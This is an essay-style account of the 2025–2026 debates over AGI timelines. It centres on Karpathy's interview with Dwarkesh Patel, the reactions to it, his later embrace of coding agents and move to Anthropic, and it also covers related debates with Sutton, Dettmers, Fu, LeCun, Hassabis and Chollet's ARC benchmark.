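Andrej Karpathy has made several of the same complaints as Marcus, but he is hard to dismiss as an outsider. He took up deep learning at the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, later helped found OpenAI, and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. On October 17, 2025, Dwarkesh Patel released a podcast interview with him that ran nearly two and a half hours, titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Within days, people had declared the AI bubble over and criticized his argument line by line. By the following spring, he had handed most of his programming to agents and accepted a job at Anthropic.

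### What he meant by an agent

Several industry leaders, including Jensen Huang, had called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy told Patel in response that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern whom a company might hire, and he said the existing products just didn't work by that standard. They weren't intelligent enough, and they were poor at operating ordinary software through a screen and keyboard (computer use) and at handling images and sound as well as text (multimodality). They also lacked continual learning, so nobody could tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about ten years to fix all this.

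Karpathy had just finished nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code that anyone could train for around $100. He said that Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, had been "net unhelpful" in the project, a remark that the programmer Simon Willison discusses on his blog (Willison, 2025). The agents were good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, but nanochat was unusual. For example, Karpathy had written his own version of a standard routine for spreading training over several chips, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. His complaint that the industry was passing off "slop" as something amazing was mainly about code that agents had written. He also said that the models were amazing and that he used agents every day.

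Karpathy also criticized how agents are trained. Developers rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the only feedback on thousands of words of reasoning is whether the final answer was right, so mistakes in a successful attempt are reinforced too. A person, by contrast, can look back and find the step that went wrong. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he expected a major change to this part of training and then "three or four or five more". But he did not share LeCun's view that language models are the wrong foundation. At OpenAI he had once worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages by trial and error with a mouse and keyboard, and he concluded that it failed because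 it was not built on a language model.

Karpathy expected economic growth to stay at about 2% a year even after AGI. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and could not find it. He used the definition of AGI that OpenAI had when he worked there, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on intuition. When Patel asked why he had not said one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that he had watched people make predictions in AI for about fifteen years, that the remaining problems looked difficult but solvable, and that it averaged out to a decade.

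### The march of nines

Karpathy's best argument came from self-driving cars. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo took him for a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. More than ten years later, Waymo still had few cars. Karpathy also suspected that remote staff helped the cars more than the public realized, though he admitted that he did not know the details. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

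Agents need many nines of reliability because long tasks have many steps. LeCun's formula for words also applies to steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. At 90% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
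| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | about 6,900 steps |

Each extra nine allows tasks about ten times as long. So even if Karpathy was right that every nine takes the same effort, the length of task that agents can finish would grow exponentially, and a graph of it would show rapid growth where he saw slow work. Karpathy disliked the best-known graph of this kind, from the research group METR. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Imnimo took his side in the first comment under ctoth's post *Andrej Karpathy – It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Imnimo argued that progress looks exponential on any fixed benchmark, but that the next step up is often exponentially harder, so overall progress is linear; the table fits both descriptions.

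Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, going from a 90% demonstration to 99.999% reliability would take roughly seven to ten years, which is close to Karpathy's estimate, though he never did this calculation. He also had little evidence that software agents would improve at the same pace as self-driving cars, and Patel pressed him on it. Cars first had to learn to see and to make sense of odd situations, whereas LLMs pick up much of that in training. Putting an agent into a new job might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of that ability the models really got from training. Patel added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy granted that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than the physical world.

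Agents can run tests and undo their mistakes, which the formula ignores, but this weakens LeCun's argument more than Karpathy's. An agent that catches most of its errors still misses some, and eliminating those could take years. But Karpathy allowed that only some work needs so many nines of reliability. A fault in a company's software can leak millions of people's personal details, while a weekend project can break without hurting anybody. A lot of valuable work falls in between, because a person can check the result. By 2026 OpenAI's researchers relied on agents that still needed frequent help, so agents became very useful well before they were as reliable as Karpathy wanted.

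### Reports of a popped bubble

Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs the prediction-market company TradeFox, wrote on X that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Roytburg quoted him in Fortune, which asked in the article's headline whether Karpathy had just popped it. Others concluded that Marcus had been right all along.

This went well beyond what Karpathy had said. When Patel asked him whether the industry was building too many data centres, Karpathy mentioned the railways and the telecoms boom of the 1990s, but said he didn't know that there was any overbuilding and thought the world would "gobble up" the new capacity. He may have been wrong, but citing him as predicting a crash means ignoring that answer. Roytburg's article was fairer than its headline and made clear that Karpathy thought the problems could be solved.

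John Coogan, who hosts the technology show TBPN, jokingly announced the end of the bubble and told people to sell their AI shares and invest in food, water, shelter and guns, since even the steam engine was "mid". He then said things weren't that bad, but that people in technology were feeling whiplash because Richard Sutton, another of Patel's guests, had also just been dismissive of LLMs. He noticed that Karpathy's decade matched a September 2024 essay in which Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary that shares its name with Coogan's show, then listed the advice about guns among the signs of panic in tech circles.

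Investors did not panic. According to the digest, Amazon rose 1.3% that Monday and Oracle fell nearly 5%, but one day's movements in two stocks are weak evidence of how investors received an interview. The entrepreneur Danielle Fong said that "narrative bubbles pop more easily than market bubbles".

### The clarifying post

Karpathy responded with a long post on X that revisited the interview's main subjects and added links. He wrote that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with the views at an AI house party in San Francisco or on Twitter, but still quite optimistic compared with a "rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". He thought ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for AGI.

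In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that if Karpathy's ten-year timeline is five to ten times longer than the party guests', they must expect AGI in one or two years. People in Mowshowitz's own circle expected it in four to ten. Karpathy had compared himself with the most excitable people he knew. His timeline was at most about twice as long as Altman's or Hassabis's.

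The post probably dates from October 18, the day after the episode. Willison linked to it in an update to his October 18 entry, but the update has no timestamp, so he could have added it after that day. A later retelling dates the post to October 21. But Roytburg quoted it in an article that Fortune published at 1:36 p.m. Eastern time that day, so Karpathy would have had to post it that same morning. The retelling may have taken its date from the press coverage.

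### Musk's coding contest

Elon Musk proposed a programming contest between Karpathy and Grok 5, the forthcoming model from his company xAI, like the 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Reports differ about what prompted him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk challenges legendary AI researcher Karpathy to an AI coding showdown*, he was responding to a clip in which Karpathy put AGI a decade away and ranked Grok 5 several months behind GPT-4, which would have been odd because xAI had not released Grok 5. According to dev.ua's *Musk challenged renowned AI guru Andrey Karpaty*, Musk was commenting under one of Karpathy's own posts and began by praising it, especially the point about teaching children physics early. This version is more believable because Karpathy had made that point in the interview. Karpathy politely declined, saying that his contribution would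 "trend to ~zero" and that he would rather work with the model than against it.

Musk's offer of a contest didn't answer Karpathy's criticism of agents, because Karpathy could have lost badly without being wrong. Programming contests consist of short, self-contained problems that a computer can mark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 had already solved 10 of the 12 problems from that year's university world finals. Karpathy's complaint was that agents made mistakes on unusual code and could not do an employee's job. Musk could have tested that by asking Grok 5 to write nanochat. The offer was good-natured, and there's no sign that it did Karpathy any harm.

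### The rebuttals

Mowshowitz wrote the most thorough reply to the interview. He agreed that it was too early to call 2025 the year of the agent, and thought 2026 might deserve the name. But a decade seemed to him "like an eternity" for developing the features that Karpathy found missing. He argued that a model could imitate continual learning by keeping its knowledge in the context window (the text it can take into account at one time), and that developers had hardly tried this.

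A reader objected that this makes the model an amnesiac who has to consult a book before each decision. Someone playing Super Mario for the first time walks into a monster and dies. On the second attempt they remember to jump, by the third they jump without thinking, and later they can apply the habit to new obstacles. In this reader's view, notes supply the memory but not the skill. Hacker News users had the same argument. skissane suggested giving an agent a file of lessons to update after every session, and TheOtherHobbes replied that the file would soon outgrow the context window. Each side has been partly right so far, since models still lack continual learning but have become capable research agents without it.

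Mowshowitz thought the real disagreement might be about acceleration. Karpathy expected AI to improve over the next decade at about the same rate as in the last one. Mowshowitz found this hard to believe because investment was huge and AI was already helping to build AI. Karpathy argued that programmers have always had tools that sped them up, from compilers to search engines, so an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades without changing measured economic growth. Patel had challenged this in the interview, pointing out that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 2% a year without any single magical invention. Karpathy said he understood the argument but did not feel it intuitively. His critics were closer to right about acceleration, because AI's effect on its own development has since become much larger, although that doesn't settle how it will affect economic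 growth.

Other parts of Mowshowitz's reply rely on confidence. When Karpathy described why it is hard to make models reflect on what they read, or to reward individual steps of their reasoning, Mowshowitz mostly answered that the problems sounded solvable. He liked the phrase "skill issue", slang for blaming the user instead of the tool, and applied it to accountants who weren't getting more done with AI.

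Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, conceded almost everything that Karpathy had said about LLMs and still expected AGI before 2028. He argued that companies don't hire a model by itself. A product like Claude Code surrounds the model with ordinary software that finds the right documents and coordinates the work, and he thought that improvements to this software had mattered more than improvements to the models. He also defined AGI differently, by whether companies actually replace knowledge workers with it. For that, he wrote, AI only has to match the worse half of the workforce, who are not getting any better. His evidence for their incompetence is mostly jokes about bad customer service. His argument about software is a good one, but it is compatible with everything Karpathy said, because a system could replace millions of mediocre office workers in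 2027 and still be years away from doing every valuable task.

### Two meanings of "agent" and the length of a decade

Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard Karpathy say they were ten years off. He found that the two of them were using different definitions of "agent". Willison defined a coding agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and very good ones already existed. He agreed that agents that learn continually and replace a human employee would not arrive in 2025. With these two definitions, "the year of agents" and "the decade of agents" can both be true, and some of the argument about the interview was about what "agent" means.

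Others accepted the ten-year timeline and found it alarming. Rob Miles, who makes videos about the risks of AI, found it strange that AGI in a decade had become the "anti hype" position, because a decade might not be enough time to prepare. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought people had lost sight of the big picture if they were now debating whether AI would take every job in two years or in ten to twenty. He wanted to be able to say both that current AI was slop and that AI might transform the world, or end it, within five to twenty years. Mowshowitz agreed with both about the urgency and was struck by how far the mood had shifted when "objectively nothing has happened".

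### Backlash, applause and misreading

Nobody has counted the posts on X, so the proportions of praise and criticism there are unknown. Among people who wrote at length, praise was common and real hostility was hard to find. In Understanding AI, a writer who places himself between the enthusiasts and the sceptics said he found himself "nodding along". Schwarz, a professional forecaster, praised Karpathy for taking a middle position that was neither doomer nor sceptic. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, distinguished his message from those of Marcus and the technology critic Ed Zitron. Miessler called him wrong but also brilliant. The Hacker News post had 932 points and 821 comments after about a day, but many of the comments are about whether a machine can find the night sky beautiful, so they are a poor guide to what people thought of Karpathy.

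Mowshowitz, Miessler and Willison all responded to Karpathy's arguments, and each accepted some of them. None questioned his motives or competence. The misreading came mainly from people who quoted him, with approval or excited alarm, as having declared the boom over. Altman and Brockman had responded to Marcus's 2022 essay with jokes, although Karpathy's language was, if anything, ruder. Karpathy's standing as a builder of these systems must have helped him get a more serious hearing. It probably also helped that he kept saying he was optimistic and described the faults as work to be done, whereas Marcus had written that deep learning was hitting a wall.

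### From slop to agents

On November 16, a month after the interview, Karpathy published a short theory of which tasks AI would master. He argued that if a computer can check the result of a task, a model can practise it repeatedly and become extremely good at it. Programming fits that description better than almost any other job.

On December 19, Karpathy praised Claude Code as a new kind of interaction with AI, a "little spirit/ghost" that lives on the user's computer. A week later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He sensed that the new tools could make him ten times more powerful, and he blamed his failure to get that boost on "skill issue", the phrase Mowshowitz had used in October. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, sets these posts in order and links them to the winter holidays, when many developers had time to try the agents properly.

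In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with a number of exceptions that he did not list. He credited better models, which could now persist coherently with long tasks. By March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, he told the podcast No Priors. According to 夕小瑶科技说's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he had worried as a doctoral student about leaving his chips idle, and now he worried about not giving his agents enough to do.

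Nanochat shows the change most clearly. Agents were no help with it in October 2025, but by March Karpathy had released autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments on nanochat, with little supervision, to find better ways of training it. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, Shopify software that Lütke first wrote in 2005. After two days and about 120 experiments, the agent had made Liquid 53% faster at its main job. Lütke had 974 automated tests to catch any change that broke the program, so this was the kind of task that Karpathy's theory describes.

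In April he used the same theory to explain why people disagreed so much about AI. OpenAI's free voice assistant got very simple questions wrong, while its best paid coding agent could work for an hour and correctly reorganize an entire program. Coding had improved faster because tests give a clear training signal and business customers will pay for it.

### The move to Anthropic

Karpathy joined Anthropic on May 19, 2026. He went to work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, under Nicholas Joseph, who said he would build a team to speed up this research with Claude (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). The news surprised people who knew his history with OpenAI and his liking for open work. It was also a change of plan, because he had told Patel the previous October that he did not think he would uniquely improve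 what a frontier lab was doing, and that he could do more good through Eureka Labs, his education company.

Anthropic, whose chief executive had one of the shortest timelines in the industry, hired Karpathy seven months after he accused that industry of pretending. His dissent evidently did not ruin his career. But he had publicly changed his mind about agents by then, so his hiring isn't evidence of how Anthropic would treat a candidate who still thought they were slop. The job also gave him a stake in Anthropic's success. When he wrote in June that working software was increasingly coming "out on a tap", he was writing about Claude Fable 5, his employer's new model.

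### Five thousand people

In October 2026, a year after the interview, Karpathy grouped the world's people by their experience of AI. He roughly estimated that 6 billion had barely touched an LLM, another 1 to 2 billion occasionally used a free chatbot, and 20 million used the best public models for serious work in fields such as programming and mathematics. Only about 5,000 had access to the strongest systems inside the labs. According to 爱范儿's *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI，卡帕西：80亿人正被加速甩开* (2026), these people could watch thousands of agents work together for weeks on one large project. Karpathy wrote that most professionals saw a modest benefit, while a few were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (quoted in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

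People probably judge AI by the version they use. But this explanation is a limited answer to sceptics because it depends on evidence that people outside the labs cannot inspect. They have to trust insiders, many of whom work for the companies selling the product. The explanation also does not account for Karpathy's own dissent. In October 2025 he was using the best public agents every day, which would have put him among the 20 million, and he still reported that they did not work as employees.

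### What changed his mind

Karpathy's experience with the tools seems to have persuaded him more than the rebuttals did. His posts from December to March describe what agents had begun to do on his own computer, and they give no sign that Mowshowitz or Miessler had convinced him of anything. His praise for how Anthropic had packaged Claude Code gives some support to Miessler's argument that the surrounding software mattered more than the models, but in February he attributed the improvement mainly to the models. He had already published his own theory about checkable tasks, which may have made the change easier for him to accept.

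Karpathy has dropped his claim that agents are poor at serious programming, but he does not appear to have withdrawn the ten-year estimate. His definition of an agent also required continual learning, which models still lack, and his definition of AGI requires the ability to do every economically valuable task, including those a computer cannot grade. A person could therefore be amazed by coding agents and still hold to 2035. But that would be a strange position for Karpathy, who describes the curve as going vertical and whose job is to use Claude to speed up the development of its successors.

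People with opposite views have cited Karpathy's reversal. 夕小瑶科技说 used it to warn readers who think little of AI not to be too hasty, since Karpathy had shared their view a year earlier. The podcast host Rob Wiblin used it as an example of how sharply expert opinion swings. He had recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the previous year, and by the time he published it the mood had turned again. He found the new evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks. He also said Karpathy had "completely reversed" his view, which is too strong, given that Karpathy called the early agents "extremely impressive" in the first minute of the interview.

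In October 2025 Coogan wrote that LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen now looked great because Karpathy agreed with them. Mowshowitz objected that forecasters should look good when their predictions come true, and that someone else making the same prediction means little. His objection also applies to people who cite Karpathy's change of mind as proof that AGI is near. Autoresearch, which anyone can run, would be better evidence.

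## Written debates, benchmarks and bets

About two weeks before the interview that made him a dissenter, Karpathy wrote a long reply to Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning and had just told Patel in an interview that LLMs were a dead end. In the months that followed, people replied seriously to several more critics of the industry by restating their arguments, checking the numbers or proposing a test. In some of these debates, one side conceded some points.

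### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

People who believe in scaling like to quote Sutton, which makes him an awkward critic for them. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploited growing computing power had beaten methods that relied on researchers' built-in knowledge. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, released on September 26, 2025, he disagreed that LLMs were an example of this, though they looked like the best one yet. He argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say but gets no feedback from the world on whether the statement was right, so it has no real goal. It also stops learning once its developers release it. Sutton wanted agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning for as long as they run, as animals do, and he thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would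 be most of the way to understanding intelligence.

Patel objected during the interview that imitating people could give a model a good starting point for learning by trial and error. Sutton rejected this too. He argued that if the training provides no way to tell which answer is right, what the model has picked up doesn't count as knowledge and can't serve as a starting point.

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) observed that Sutton's essay had become "a bit of biblical text" at the frontier labs, where researchers judge an idea by whether it benefits automatically from more computing power. He conceded much of the criticism. People wrote the text that LLMs learn from, chose the examples for the next stage of training and designed the problems for reinforcement learning. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025),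 he accepted that the field has no single clean algorithm that developers could release into the world to learn on its own. He also thought researchers might be putting too much effort into exploiting the current method and too little into looking for others.

But Karpathy doubted that such an algorithm was within reach. People who believe in it usually cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go without studying human games, and animals. Go, however, is a closed game with fixed rules, unlike most of life. As for animals, Karpathy pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within an hour, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Training on internet text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution in LLMs. The result is less like an animal than a "ghost", an imperfect copy of what people have written.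 He thought ghosts might gradually become more like animals, or might stay as different from them as aeroplanes are from birds and still change the world.

Patel wrote a follow-up essay in early October, which began by making Sutton's case as strongly as he could. LLMs use a great deal of computing power while people work with them and learn nothing from it. They also need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the supply of human writing is limited. Patel then denied that imitation and reinforcement learning are rivals. AlphaGo started from human games and still beat the best human players, even though AlphaZero later did better without using human games. He ended by granting that Sutton had identified real gaps, and guessed that if LLMs did reach AGI first, the systems they then built would follow Sutton's design.

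Both replies made concessions, while Sutton kept his position and began acting on it. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. On that page, the two also call synthetic data (training material that models generate) "a big mistake".

Events since then have favoured Patel on the starting point. Developers built the coding and research agents of 2026 by training LLMs further with reinforcement learning, a combination Sutton said could not work. Sutton still has a case on continual learning. In May 2026 Google's Oriol Vinyals said that models still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder. Sutton's claim that LLMs are a "dead end" is also hard to refute, because he gave no date by which they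 should stop improving, and a better method could replace them after they have transformed the economy.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for finding ways to run and train models with less memory, which he discusses in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026). On December 10, 2025, he posted *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which bases its argument on the physics of computer chips.

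A chip has to move data to the circuits that do arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than data movement does. Dettmers illustrates this with caches, the small stores of memory on a processor. The larger ones use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they sit farther from those circuits. He writes that an engineer could easily put 10 exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second) on one chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to keep up.

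Dettmers combines this with a general rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the resources used for the one before. For years GPUs, the chips that train AI, also improved exponentially, which offset the growing need for resources. Dettmers says this ended around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance for the money. Since then manufacturers have added one-time improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic with shorter numbers, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He thinks that improvements in linking chips together will run out in 2026 or 2027, and that scaling has one or two years left. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same resource constraints as human engineers, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not set off runaway improvement.

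Dan Fu replied within a week with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and leads kernel research at Together AI, a company that sells computing power for AI. Kernels are the low-level programs that tell a GPU what to do. Fu accepted that hardware has limits but argued that nobody is near them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' maximum arithmetic speed, and inference, when models answer users' questions, often uses less than 10%. The models in use in late 2025 were also trained on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs came into use.

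A rough calculation shows how much this could add up to. A training run's effective computing power is the number of chips, times the maximum speed of each, times the share of that speed it uses. Suppose better software doubles that share from 20% to 40%, a level some earlier models reached, and developers switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only about fifteen values, so each small block of them needs an extra scaling factor, but NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* gives a speed 1.9 times that of 8-bit training. Suppose also that the run uses 100,000 GPUs instead of the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek-V3. The last column of the table applies Dettmers's rule, assuming that each equal step of progress takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

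| Change | Computing power multiplied by | Steps of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use 40% of the chips' speed instead of 20% | 2 | 0.30 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 GPUs instead of 2,048 | 49 | 1.69 |
| All three | 186 | 2.27 |

Fu is right that there was a lot of room, since 186 times is a huge increase even before counting any gain in chip speed. But under Dettmers's rule it amounts to little more than two steps, and most of that comes from buying more GPUs, which is the expensive way to make progress. The software gains are also limited, because a run that uses 20% of its chips' speed can become at most five times as efficient by using them better. DeepSeek was also catching up. Musk's xAI had already trained a model on roughly 100,000 GPUs by early 2025, so the factor of 49 is much smaller for the richest labs.

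The figure for inference is harder to interpret, because Dettmers could cite it as well. To write one token, a model has to read all its active parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. At 8 bits, that is two operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2024, can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a model serving one person uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Serving 30 people at once lets the chip use each parameter it reads 30 times, which raises that share to about 10%. The memory problem that Dettmers described therefore explains part of the idle 90%. Software can reduce the problem by serving more users at once or storing the parameters in fewer bits, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many can be served together.

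Neither man's argument includes an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs, and without that number a limit on hardware cannot show that AGI is impossible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with little energy. Dettmers uses the brain to argue that humans have reached their own limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a baby with a larger brain. A data centre does not have that constraint. The claim in his title also depends on how he defines AGI. He insists that AGI must do physical work, and thinks robots will have little effect because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Most of the company leaders he is arguing against leave physical work out of their definitions, as he complains.

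He suggested that Google's Gemini 3 might mark a plateau after which models would stop improving meaningfully, but they improved faster in 2026 than in 2025. His other shorter-term prediction, that scaling would end by late 2027, is still open. Much of the essay depends on his claim about 2018, but he gave no series of prices or speeds to support it.

Dettmers was ruder than Fu. He accused believers in AGI of "very sloppy thinking" and traced their ideas to Oxford philosophers and a Bay Area echo chamber. Fu's side didn't respond to that and answered his point about chips. On January 22, 2026 the two appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), whose chapter list includes a section on their agreement that AI matters because of how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu said that agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he called the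 "final boss" of programming. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. He had already said in a blog post that AI wrote more than 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictated remarks. This is consistent with his essay, which predicted that AI would spread everywhere and become very useful, and it shows that a person's opinion about AGI may be a poor guide to what they think of the tools.

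### "Normal technology" and "AI 2027"

Dettmers thinks adoption is the limiting factor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made the fullest case for this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguished inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the time people and institutions take to change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slower still where a mistake can kill someone, whatever the models could do in tests.

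In the same month, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over AI research during 2027 and produce superintelligence by the end of that year. The two documents became shorthand for opposite views. That summer the *AI 2027* side published a long critique, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that adoption was already quick, since doctors, lawyers and programmers were using chatbots at work whether or not their institutions had a policy on it. It also questioned whether the speed limits on earlier inventions would apply to one that could do research. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their argument in September, partly to correct readers who thought they had said AI was overrated.

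In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk of what they agreed on. They distinguished today's AI from "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can. They wrote that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal at all. They agreed that it might not arrive this decade, that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that AI systems would soon master most existing benchmarks while still failing at some ordinary tasks. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company.

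Each side kept its forecast, but the statement showed that many of their disagreements followed from a single one, about whether strong AGI is close. In it, both sides also corrected common misreadings of their work. "Normal technology" did not mean that superintelligence would change nothing, and *AI 2027* did not mean that its authors were certain about the date. These clarifications are useful, but the statement is weaker as a settlement. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted in their original essay that one sudden threshold called AGI was a helpful idea, so by accepting "strong AGI" as a dividing line for the purposes of the statement, they agreed to argue in their opponents' terms.

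The prediction about benchmarks has since come true. Amodei's report that AI is now speeding up its own development fits *AI 2027* better, but it concerns work inside AI companies, where adoption is easiest, so it is weak evidence about adoption in hospitals.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said in an interview that it does not, because human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to people only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. He gave chess as an example of something people are bad at. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that no finite system can be the best at everything, but said a brain can in principle learn anything a computer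 can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary and then gave a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A visual task that assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern can do so in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, so there are that many possible tasks. The brain has about 10^14 connections. At 32 bits each, a complete description of it takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so all possible brains together could perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those tasks. Because this is a vanishingly small fraction, LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

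The arithmetic is correct, but by this standard nothing could be general. Nearly all of those tasks are meaningless lists of answers with no pattern, and no machine that fits in the universe could store even one. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because an old laptop with unlimited memory and time would pass. LeCun made this point when he replied that being able to compute something in principle matters little if it would take forever. People who ask about AGI want to know about tasks that somebody would pay for or find interesting, and neither definition is about those in particular.

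Even so, both men argued on the merits. Hassabis granted that there must be some specialization, and LeCun granted that a person with endless pens and paper could compute anything. The exchange didn't visibly change when either of them expected human-level AI. By the following May, LeCun was using a different criterion for intelligence, one that people can try to measure, unlike a count of Boolean functions. According to The Decoder, he told his LinkedIn followers that intelligence lies in solving new problems without training for them, and quoted a saying in the spirit of the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

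### Chollet turns an objection into a test

François Chollet began trying to measure intelligence in 2019, when he argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A student who has memorized a thousand past exam questions may do well on the exam but be unable to answer a new kind of question.

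Chollet built a test on this idea, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, a rule might fill every enclosed shape with blue and leave open shapes unchanged. The tasks require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task has its own rule, so memorizing the answer to one doesn't help with the next, and Chollet kept some tasks secret.

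In June 2024 François Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said the company had led AI labs to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about LLMs had drawn people and money away from all other approaches. At the same time, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, offering more than a million dollars for progress on Chollet's ARC benchmark.

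The first substantial reply came within days, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each task, kept those that reproduced the examples and got about 50% on the public tasks. GPT-4o on its own scored about 5% on a hidden set. That December, OpenAI had ARC Prize test an early version of its reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. In the table, "adapted" means that somebody prepared the model or built additional software for the test, and "standard" means that nobody did. o3's setup counts as adapted because OpenAI had included many of the public practice tasks in the model's training.

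| Date | Test | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | about 50%, on public tasks |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | early o3 | | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing power |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 as released | 53% | |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 85% | |
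| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best frontier models | under 1% | |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
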